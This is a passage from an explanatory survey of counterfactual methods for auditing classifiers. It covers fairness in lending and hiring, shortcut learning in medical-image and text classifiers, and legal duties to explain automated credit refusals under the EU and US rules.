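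The comparison produces a score called Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC). Each person's list of feature contributions is scaled to length 1, and the score is half the distance between the two lists. It is 0 if the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 if the contributions are exactly opposite. Popoola and Sheppard are most concerned about pairs who receive the same decision for different reasons, which they call "Regime B", because ordinary fairness statistics cannot detect them. They argue that a model that treats pairs this way breaks American lending law, which forbids lenders to apply different standards to different groups.

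The comparison covered ordinary neural networks, networks trained with existing fairness methods, and networks trained to keep the CEC score low. The table includes one of the existing methods, which constrains the difference in error rates between groups. The mortgage data are American records from 2024.

| Data | Training | Difference in error rates | Same outcome, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
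| Adult | Ordinary | 0.124 | 68% |
| Adult | Constrained error rates | 0.048 | 93% |
| Adult | Low CEC score | 0.062 | 1% |
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.210 | 68% |
| German credit | Constrained error rates | 0.212 | 90% |
| German credit | Low CEC score | 0.018 | 17% |
| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.006 | 51% |
| Mortgages | Constrained error rates | 0.045 | 51% |
| Mortgages | Low CEC score | 0.008 | 1% |

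The Adult results support the main claim best, because constraining the error rates brought the groups' outcomes closer together while the share of pairs with different reasoning rose. On the German data, the constraint did not reduce the difference in error rates, so those results are weak evidence about models with fair outcomes. The last method's low shares are unsurprising because its training directly minimised the score.

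The percentages may also overstate how often models apply different standards. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a loan of 15 thousand, one missed payment and a flagged postcode. Two matched people share these values, except that one earns 51 thousand and the other 49 thousand. Income contributes 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second, and the other features contribute nothing. The loan classifier approves both by the same formula, but their contributions are exactly opposite, so the CEC score is 1. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can raise the score, but say that the quality of the match limits this effect. For people near the reference point, scaling the lists to length 1 removes that limit. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a pair more closely. The auditor can then test whether changing the same feature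 by the same amount affects both people equally.

### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, returns to direct switching, but applies it to every decision and changes all the known proxies together. The auditor sets a candidate's protected attributes and proxies to the values of the privileged group and calculates

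shift = original score − score after the change

A negative shift means these features lowered the candidate's score. The audit flags a decision if the change would reverse it. For the loan classifier, both Ana and Ben have a shift of −1, but the audit flags only Ben's refusal.

Commercial hiring software was not available for the study, so Barach trained logistic regression models on two public datasets as stand-ins. On the Adult dataset, "advancing" a candidate meant predicting an income above $50,000. The model included sex, race and whether a person was over 40 as inputs and, as expected, used them. Changing these attributes reversed 8.0% of its decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the model had rejected someone who would have advanced after the change. The remaining reversals were people who had advanced but would have been rejected after it.

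Barach ranked the decisions by the size of the shift so that human reviewers could check the most suspicious ones first. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. But the two scores used to calculate the shift already show which rejections would be reversed, so reviewers could check only that 0.9% and find every case the test can detect.

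A more useful result for auditors comes from an earlier version of the method, which scored each decision by the share of the total feature contributions that came from protected features. This score ranked reversed decisions lower than a random order would have, because it did not include how close each candidate was to the threshold. Similarly, the flag lowers Ana's and Ben's scores by the same amount, but only Ben is close enough to the threshold for this to change the decision.

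The audit also lists the factors behind a shift in score. One candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the change. The audit listed sex (−9.8 points), age (−7.2) and race (−4.5), which account for about 21.5 of the 38 points. These figures come from a simple linear model fitted to the scores, so they can leave out part of the effect. The reversal is more reliable because it comes from the audited model.

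Reversing the flagged decisions reduced the difference between the groups but did not remove it. Women had advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men before the correction and at 0.449 times after it. For race, the ratio rose from 0.386 to 0.582. Education, working hours and other features that the audit treated as legitimate are also correlated with sex and race. Barach describes a large shift as a signal for human review, "not a verdict".

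### What outcome statistics and the law add

A responsive pair proves that a classifier uses a feature, and a reversed decision proves that the feature was decisive in one case, but how much worse a group fares overall depends on who applies. Suppose applications are spread evenly over the allowed values. The classifier approves 43% of applications with flagged postcodes and 57% of the others, a ratio of 0.76. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so the lender would fail the test if the protected group lived entirely in flagged postcodes and the comparison group lived entirely elsewhere. If only half of the protected group lived in flagged postcodes, the ratio would be 0.88 and the lender would pass with the same formula.

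Auditors can estimate such differences without explanations. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups, using queries chosen from a pool of realistic inputs. Their method also identifies where the difference is greatest and is designed to avoid reconstructing the owner's model. New York City requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools. According to Barach, the audits must report selection rates and the ratios between groups.

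Outcome statistics can also mislead. At Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate to graduate programmes, but the apparent bias disappeared once analysts accounted for which departments people applied to. Goethals and colleagues warn that analysts may be able to explain away a difference with a variable that the model never uses. Counterfactuals help because they identify features that change the model's decisions.

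Neither kind of evidence can certify that a classifier is fair in every sense. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc explanations cannot establish fair reasoning without causal assumptions, and they cite models built to hide discrimination from SHAP and LIME. This is consistent with the theorems of Yadav and colleagues, which cover the narrower question of whether a feature can change a decision.

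The law may also permit a feature that disadvantages a group. Goethals and colleagues explain that such indirect discrimination can be justified if the feature is necessary and proportionate. To defend the postcode flag, the lender would need evidence about repayment and about the alternatives to using postcodes, which it cannot get by querying the classifier.

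## Finding dependence on features that should not matter

An auditor can test whether a loan classifier depends on postcode by changing the postcode in an application, because the lender records it in its own column. The input to an image classifier is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel represents the lighting, the camera or the hospital. The auditor therefore has to find out which features the image classifier uses before testing any of them.

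The main concern is shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but should not affect the decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. One hospital's images were pinker and the other's more purple. In the training data, 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. The network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same imbalance. Its accuracy was only 55%, barely better than guessing, on test images where every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common.

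### Why heat maps miss many shortcuts

A heat map is a form of feature attribution that colours each pixel by its contribution to the output. It works well when a shortcut occupies a particular part of the image. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to photographs of celebrities and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. When they trained a classifier to detect smiles, its heat maps highlighted the watermark, sometimes instead of the mouth.

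A map of pixel contributions can fail to show that a classifier depends on colour balance, because colour balance is a property of the whole image. Suppose a pink tint lowers a classifier's output by 0.2 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the pixels share this effect equally, each lowers the output by about 0.000004, and no region stands out on the map. A map that highlights a tumour also does not show whether the tumour's colour, shape or texture mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels.

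Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that attribution can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or position. It also cannot highlight a missing feature, even when its absence decides the classification.

Comparing many heat maps can reveal patterns that no single map shows. The SpRAy method sorts the maps into groups, which ideally correspond to different ways of reaching a decision. Delzer and Bender found that it worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was a bright or dark background, but failed when it was a person's gender, which involves many small features. On one version of the tissue data, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to cover part of a few healthy samples, and missed the difference in colour between the hospitals.

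### The audit procedure

Altered images avoid these problems because they show what the change looks like, even if it affects the whole image. An audit based on them has five steps:

1. Generate two altered versions of each image, one for each of the classifier's possible decisions.
2. Submit both to the classifier and discard any pair that does not receive the intended decisions.
3. Ask experts to compare the two versions and name the differences, without telling them which version received which decision.
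4. Count how often each difference occurs across many images, and in which direction.
5. Change a suspected feature by itself and measure how the classifier responds.

The second step is the validity check described earlier. The third step needs experts because software can show that pixels have changed, but someone who knows the subject has to name the change ("more skin grooves", for example). Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) agree in *Explaining counterfactual images* that physicians' expertise makes medical classifiers easier to audit this way.

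The last step is necessary because two versions of an image usually differ in several ways, and the decision may have depended on only some of them.

### Making realistic altered images

A search that changes pixels freely tends to produce adversarial examples, which differ from the original in ways too faint or strange for an expert to describe. Auditors therefore use a generator, a second model that has learned what real images look like.

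One approach trains the generator against the classifier. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a method of this kind called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The user supplies an image and a target output, and the generator returns an altered image. Its training rewards three things:

- **Realism.** Another network tries to distinguish the altered images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
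- **The intended output.** The classifier's output for the altered image should be close to the target.
- **Similarity.** Running the altered image back through the generator, with the original output as the target, should approximately restore the original image.

Another approach uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can therefore turn pure noise into a realistic image in many small steps. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) combined a diffusion model with a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. At each step, the diffusion model makes the image more realistic, the classifier moves it towards the desired class, and a distance penalty keeps it close to the original. The process starts from a partly noisy version of the patient's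 image instead of pure noise, which helps to preserve the blood vessels.

An ordinary classifier is a poor guide for altering images, because tiny changes that mean nothing to a doctor can change its output. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to resist such changes. It was a better guide but less accurate, so they followed its directions only as far as these roughly agreed with the ordinary classifier's. Experts could not distinguish the resulting retinal photographs from real ones, though they did better than chance on another type of scan. Using a second classifier is a drawback in an audit, because the altered image partly reflects a model other than the one being audited.

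Both approaches can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, because the generator changes whatever moves the classifier's output. A causal image model instead changes one attribute that the auditor names. As in causal recourse, it first works out a remainder and keeps it fixed during the change. Here the remainder is everything about the image that the recorded attributes do not explain. This method suits an auditor who already has a suspicion to test, but it needs training images labelled with the attribute.

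### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless conditions that resemble it:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic model known for "dermatologist-level" performance
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
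- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition, which they retrained on the original data

The ISIC collection supplied 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the Fitzpatrick17k collection supplied 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each classifier required a separate generator for each collection, ten in total, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

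For each original image and each of the five classifiers, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists first removed images with visible flaws. To keep the comparison fair, an original stayed in the audit only if its altered versions passed the checks for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs, or 960 pairs in total.

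The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had classified as malignant. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these descriptions into a standard list, but the dermatologists could still add to it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

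The table shows some of the main findings. "Background" means the skin around the lesion.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Sign of melanoma |
| Darker background | More malignant in clinical photographs | No established use |
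| Pinker background | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No established use |
| More textured background | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Hair on the background | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No established use |
| Brown spots on the background | Depends on the classifier | Possible sign of sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |

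A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both collections, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers therefore relied heavily on a feature that doctors also use. ModelDerm's training data contained no dermatoscope images, which makes its reversal on them less surprising.

A pinker background was also common, appearing in up to 42% of the dermatoscope pairs, with the highest figure for the competition model. The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, which suggests it came from lighting or camera settings rather than inflamed skin.

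DeGrave and colleagues could test this directly because ordinary software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recorded each classifier's output. The directions of the changes matched the dermatologists' counts. Making images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change some diagnoses.

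How often a feature appears depends partly on how many images it could apply to, how easily the generator can make the change, and how readily a dermatologist notices it. The frequencies therefore do not rank features by how strongly a classifier responds to them. Pinkness appeared most often for the competition model, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to the colour shift.

The evidence for dependence on background texture is weaker than for colour, because no reliable tool could add or remove skin grooves without changing anything else. Scanoma and ModelDerm responded to image pairs that differed in texture, but texture was not tested separately. One case also suggests dependence on texture. Scanoma had mistaken a harmless lesion for melanoma, and the benign version of the image had more prominent skin grooves as well as a lighter lesion. A heat map of the original image could not have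 highlighted the missing grooves.

Darker background skin was the second most frequent difference overall in the clinical photographs. It was most prominent for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The altered images cannot show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to dim lighting, because a generator may change both together. Relying on either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a further 282 images with more varied skin tones and rarer conditions.

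Scanoma's outputs most closely matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version of an image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with experts on altered images is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

### Switching the camera view in chest X-rays

The dermatology audit had no known shortcut to find, so it could not measure how reliably the procedure detects one. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut and varied its strength.

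Their classifiers checked chest images for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The direction affects how the image looks but not whether there is fluid.

Xing and colleagues selected images to create ten levels of bias. At the lowest level, 18% of the back-to-front images and 10% of the front-to-back ones showed effusion. At the highest, 81% and 0.6% did, so a classifier could do well by recognising the view and ignoring the fluid. They trained classifiers at every level, then used a causal image model to switch the view in each test image. As a control, they flipped the original images, moved them slightly or altered their colours, without changing the view.

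Switching the view changed 11% of the predictions at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The rate rose almost steadily between these levels, while the control's rate stayed flat. The classifiers at the higher levels were therefore responding to the view, not to image changes in general.

Xing and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that standard accuracy measures miss this kind of shortcut. They measured how often a classifier ranks an image with effusion above one without, which would be 50% for random guessing. Across the ten levels, this figure ranged from 84% down to 72%, so a developer might notice that something was wrong, but could not tell from the figure alone that the view was the cause.

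In a separate experiment, they tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-switched images to the training data, each with its original diagnosis. They compared this with two common remedies at three of the ten levels. The table shows how often switching the view changed the prediction.

| Training data | Lowest bias | Medium bias | Highest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 7% | 25% | 59% |
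| Rare combinations of view and diagnosis duplicated | 21% | 31% | 47% |
| Random crops, rotations, colour changes and erasures | 9% | 26% | 66% |
| View-switched images added | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Only the view-switched images kept the rate low at every level. Xing and colleagues used different generators for the training and test images, because with a single generator the classifier might have learned only to ignore that generator's artifacts. Both generators were versions of the same method, however, and could share some flaws.

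The benefit on real images was much smaller. At the highest bias, the ranking measure rose from 70.3% to 71.2% with view-switched images and to 73.4% with duplicated ones. Duplication also reduced the performance gap between the two views more than view-switching did. The real test images had the same kind of bias as the training data, so results on them may understate the benefit of ignoring the view. A hospital should still test a retrained classifier on real images from elsewhere before concluding that the shortcut is gone.

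### When the generator makes changes of its own

The most serious objection to these audits is that a generator may change more than the auditor realises. Suppose people in unflagged postcodes have missed one fewer payment on average. A generator trained on the lender's records might switch Ana's postcode and also reduce her missed payments from three to two. Her score would be 4 − 2 − 2 − 0 = 0, and the classifier would approve her. An auditor who noticed only the new postcode would think the postcode had decided her case, but switching it alone leaves her score at −1.

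The auditor can see the second change in a table, but it may be hard to notice in an image. Xing and colleagues checked their generator with separate classifiers that predict the attributes of the altered images. When the generator switched the view, these classifiers identified the new view in 99.6% of cases, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the discrepancy may come from errors by these classifiers. In the remaining cases, the generator would have added or removed signs of fluid, so a changed prediction from an effusion classifier would be correct.

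This is why the comparison between levels of bias matters more than any single change rate. The same method switched the view at every level, so its side effects are probably included in the 11% at the lowest level. They cannot easily explain the rise to 47%, which came with the change in the classifiers' training data. An auditor of a finished classifier usually has no unbiased version to compare it with and has to rely on other controls.

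One way to discount changes that the generator makes unnecessarily is to compare two generated images with each other instead of with the original, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If the generator blurs everything slightly, both images are blurred, so the blur does not appear as a difference between them. This does not help if the generator makes different unnecessary changes for each class, which the original form of their method encouraged. The network that judged realism compared each altered image with real images that had received the same classification. If malignant images happened to contain more ruler markings, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues removed this source of unnecessary changes by using real images for the comparison regardless of their classification.

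They also retrained some generators from scratch and found that the same features still varied between the two versions. This makes it less likely that a finding was an accident of one training run, but it does not rule out a bias in the method itself.

Causal image models allow two further checks. The model should return the original image when the auditor asks for no change, and also when the auditor switches an attribute and then switches it back. Xing and colleagues measured both. They also tested whether the remainder excluded the attributes, and found that it did not. In one version of their model, a simple classifier recovered the original view from the remainder almost perfectly, with a ranking measure of 97%. Traces of the old view could therefore survive the switch, which would make the audit understate how much a classifier depends on the view.

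The most convincing control is to change the suspected feature without using a generator. This was possible for colour, but there is no tool for doing this to most features of interest in medical images.

### Shortcuts in text

Text classifiers can use shortcuts too. Many researchers test them on pairs of sentences, asking the classifier to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by predicting "contradiction" whenever "never" appears, without comparing the sentences.

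*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then keeps the patterns that statistical tests show are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

An association in the data does not prove that a classifier uses the pattern, so UNMASK next applies a screening test. It looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and calculates

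r(present) = the share of these texts to which the classifier gives the associated label.

To check whether a classifier depends on the word "never", a test can measure how often it predicts "contradiction" for pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions, and compare this with the rate for non-contradictory pairs that lack the word. A significantly higher rate for pairs with "never" is a warning, but these pairs may also differ from the others in other ways.

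The confirmation step therefore rewrites the texts. One language model removes the pattern with as few edits as possible and tries to preserve the relationship between the sentences. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model from a different company checks the meaning. If either check fails, the first model rewrites the text again. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if the rewriting lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum.

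Ravuru and Srivastava tested two widely used language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Of the ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The patterns included words shared by both sentences, which were associated with "follows from", and negative words in the second sentence, which were associated with "contradicts". Another pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, yet neither classifier depended on it, so an auditor who examined only the data would have reported a shortcut that was not in use.

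They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the patterns were words that express an opinion. Such words are legitimate evidence of whether a review is favourable, so replacing them with synonyms should make little difference. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed the confirmation step, and rewriting changed predictions by less than one percentage point on average. This result also serves as a control, since it suggests that a language model's edits do not shift predictions much on their own.

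In comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the procedure found ten patterns, six of which contained terms for demographic groups. Both classifiers depended on all ten when the edits could remove several patterns at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT depended on nine. The procedure found no patterns for "male" or "female", although both were among the eight identities that people had marked in the data.

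The same code sorts the training texts into those with and without each pattern, so developers can also use it to correct the classifier. On a test of sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on shared words, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65%. On the comments, retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised accuracy for its worst group from 59% to 72%. An earlier study had reached 70% with hand-labelled groups.

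UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. The rewriting can also change more than intended. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, so they describe the measured effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

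### Semifactual edits for debugging

UNMASK removes a suspected pattern, while another method keeps the words that ought to decide the label and changes the others. The decision should then stay the same, making the altered text a semifactual. If the decision changes, the classifier was using something outside those words.

Suppose the lender says it refused Ben because of his income, his loan and his missed payments. An auditor can keep those three values and change everything else, which here is only the postcode. The classifier then approves him, so the stated reasons were incomplete. The same change does not overturn Ana's refusal, because those three features are a sufficient reason in her case. The auditor therefore needs to test many applicants.

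Semifactual edits can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if the developer adds them to the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 past borrowers from flagged postcodes defaulted, compared with 30 of 100 from elsewhere. The developer copies every record, switches the postcode flag and keeps the outcome. Each group now has 200 records and 120 defaults, a rate of 60%, so the flag no longer predicts default by itself. The classifier would also lose any real information the postcode carried about repayment, so someone has to decide beforehand that the feature should not matter.

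*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to text. People marked the phrases in each review that justified its label, called rationales. Software then made new versions of the review by replacing some of the other words, and gave each version the original label. After training, people inspected the phrases the classifier relied on and corrected it where it had used the wrong ones or missed the right ones. The classifiers became more accurate on similar texts and on texts from other sources, especially when there were few training examples.

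The view-switched X-rays follow the same logic, since they keep the diagnosis and change something that should not affect it. This method requires choosing a suspected feature in advance, whereas editing everything outside a rationale does not. But a rationale can be incomplete, and in an image the evidence that should matter may be impossible to separate from the rest. For example, a lesion's darkness and the photograph's overall darkness affect the same pixels, so nobody can mark one without the other.

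Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method by Bender and colleagues, uses a teacher, ideally a human expert, instead of a marked rationale. The method generates altered images that change the classifier's decision, and the teacher decides whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose an altered photograph has a bolder watermark and the classifier now detects a smile, but the mouth is the same. The teacher labels the photograph "not smiling", and it is added to the training data. The teacher only has to recognise a smile and does not need to know that the watermark is the shortcut.

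### How counterfactual correction compares with other methods

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to correct a classifier, using nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions had 800 training images, and the rarest combinations of class and shortcut had eight images each. The table gives accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and shortcut, so common combinations do not dominate. The first column of figures is the mean over the nine versions. The last two columns are for the tissue images. "Two-sided" means that each hospital supplied nearly all the images of one class, and "one-sided" means that only the cancer images came mostly from one hospital.

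| Method | How it corrects the classifier | All nine | Tissue, two-sided | Tissue, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the final layer on a balanced sample | 69% | 63% | 82% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to combinations with large errors | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations | 75% | 72% | 82% |
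| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 79% | 81% | 75% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images with corrected labels | 84% | 79% | 75% |

CFKD was the most accurate method on six of the nine versions, and the only one that helped substantially when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. On the one-sided tissue data, however, it brought no improvement, and accuracy for the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%. The shortcut there was a colour cast, which altered images should expose better than heat maps do, so CFKD can fail even on the kind of shortcut it should suit.

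The other four methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, and the figures above are for perfect labels. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce the labels, they got usable ones for only five of the nine versions, and the corrections usually became less effective. CFKD, which does not need these labels, did best on four of those five versions.

The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Delzer and Bender helped to develop it, and they gave Deep Feature Reweighting no separate data for retraining, although its inventors recommend using some. Most importantly, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, not a person. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly, so the practical value of CFKD depends on whether human experts can judge thousands of altered images as reliably as that network did.

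## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An auditor can query a classifier thousands of times, but a refused applicant usually gets one letter. Lenders in the European Union and the United States must by law explain refusals. European lenders must explain how the system reached its decision, while American lenders must give the main reasons.

### The refused phone contract

The main European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low.

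CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weight. This information suggested that she had very good credit, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy. The company argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more, but it lost in court in 2019.

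Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information after losing, and the Vienna city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the council's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law requires a company to disclose.

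The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, some pointed out that only a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble, mentions such a right, while others replied that the binding rights together require an explanation in practice. The Court of Justice later held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

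### What the Court asked for

Paragraph 62 of the judgment, which concerns profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone), comes closest to counterfactual explanations. The Court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia," find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation without requiring it, since "inter alia" allows other kinds and the national court decides whether the information is sufficient.

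"We would have approved you with an income of 60 thousand" describes such a variation. Paragraph 62 does not require the smallest change, or one that Ana could make. The lender could instead tell her that each missed payment counts as much as 10 thousand of income and that she was 20 thousand short. It could also give her a semifactual explanation, that no reduction in the loan alone would have changed the result.

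Three other paragraphs limit what the lender can send:

- Paragraph 59 rules out sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The loan classifier's formula might be short enough to pass, but a neural network's weights would not be.
- Paragraph 61 requires that the person can understand which of their data the system used, however complex the system is. "One missed payment would have been enough" does not tell Ana that the classifier used her postcode, so this counterfactual would probably not be sufficient by itself.
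- Paragraph 65 requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result of the actual profiling. A lender that generates explanations from a simplified copy of its classifier could have the same problem whenever the two disagree.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than paragraph 61 by adding that people must be able to understand *how* the system used their data. The press release is not binding, but a lender that follows it will be safer.

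Ana has a separate right to check the data. If the lender had recorded three missed payments when she had missed only one, she could ask to see her records and have them corrected.

### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders must give a factual explanation when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough.

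Under the official *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must give every principal reason, and the reasons must accurately describe factors it scored. The comment sets no fixed number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

It accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. For the first method, the table uses the average applicant from the section on factual explanations. For the second, suppose applicants who only just passed averaged an income of 45 thousand, a loan of 25 thousand and one missed payment, and all lived in flagged postcodes.

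| Feature | Ana's points compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −2 | −2 |
| Income | −1 | −0.5 |
| Loan | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Postcode flag | −0.5 | 0 |

The lender could list all four features under the first method. Under the second, it would list only missed payments and income, so Ana would not learn about the postcode.

The CFPB also does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. Its example is that a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana's letter could therefore list only "missed payments" and "income", with no indication of what would have been enough.

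When Congress amended the Act in 1976, it expected applicants to benefit from knowing, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or were already overextended, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Such knowledge may help people understand a refusal, but Cheon and colleagues found that lists of reasons often contain no single item that an applicant could change to get approved.

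The duty remains in force even though the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance, because withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question the content of any of the 67 documents covered by the withdrawal notice.

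A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. One is the rule's assertion that the Act does not cover neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group, so learning that her postcode counted against her may give Ana weaker grounds to challenge the decision. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the rule in a federal court on 29 October 2026.

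States can require more. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help Ana if her payment record were wrong, but the data alone would not show her how the classifier used it.

### Newer rights in Europe

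The right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, the Court of Justice held that a third party's credit score is itself the decision if the lender relies on it decisively, so a lender cannot always avoid the right by buying the score from another company. But the right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the case.

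Two newer laws are broader in this respect. One is Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the similar wording of the GDPR is an important guide to what these explanations should contain, so the ruling in CK's case may also influence them.

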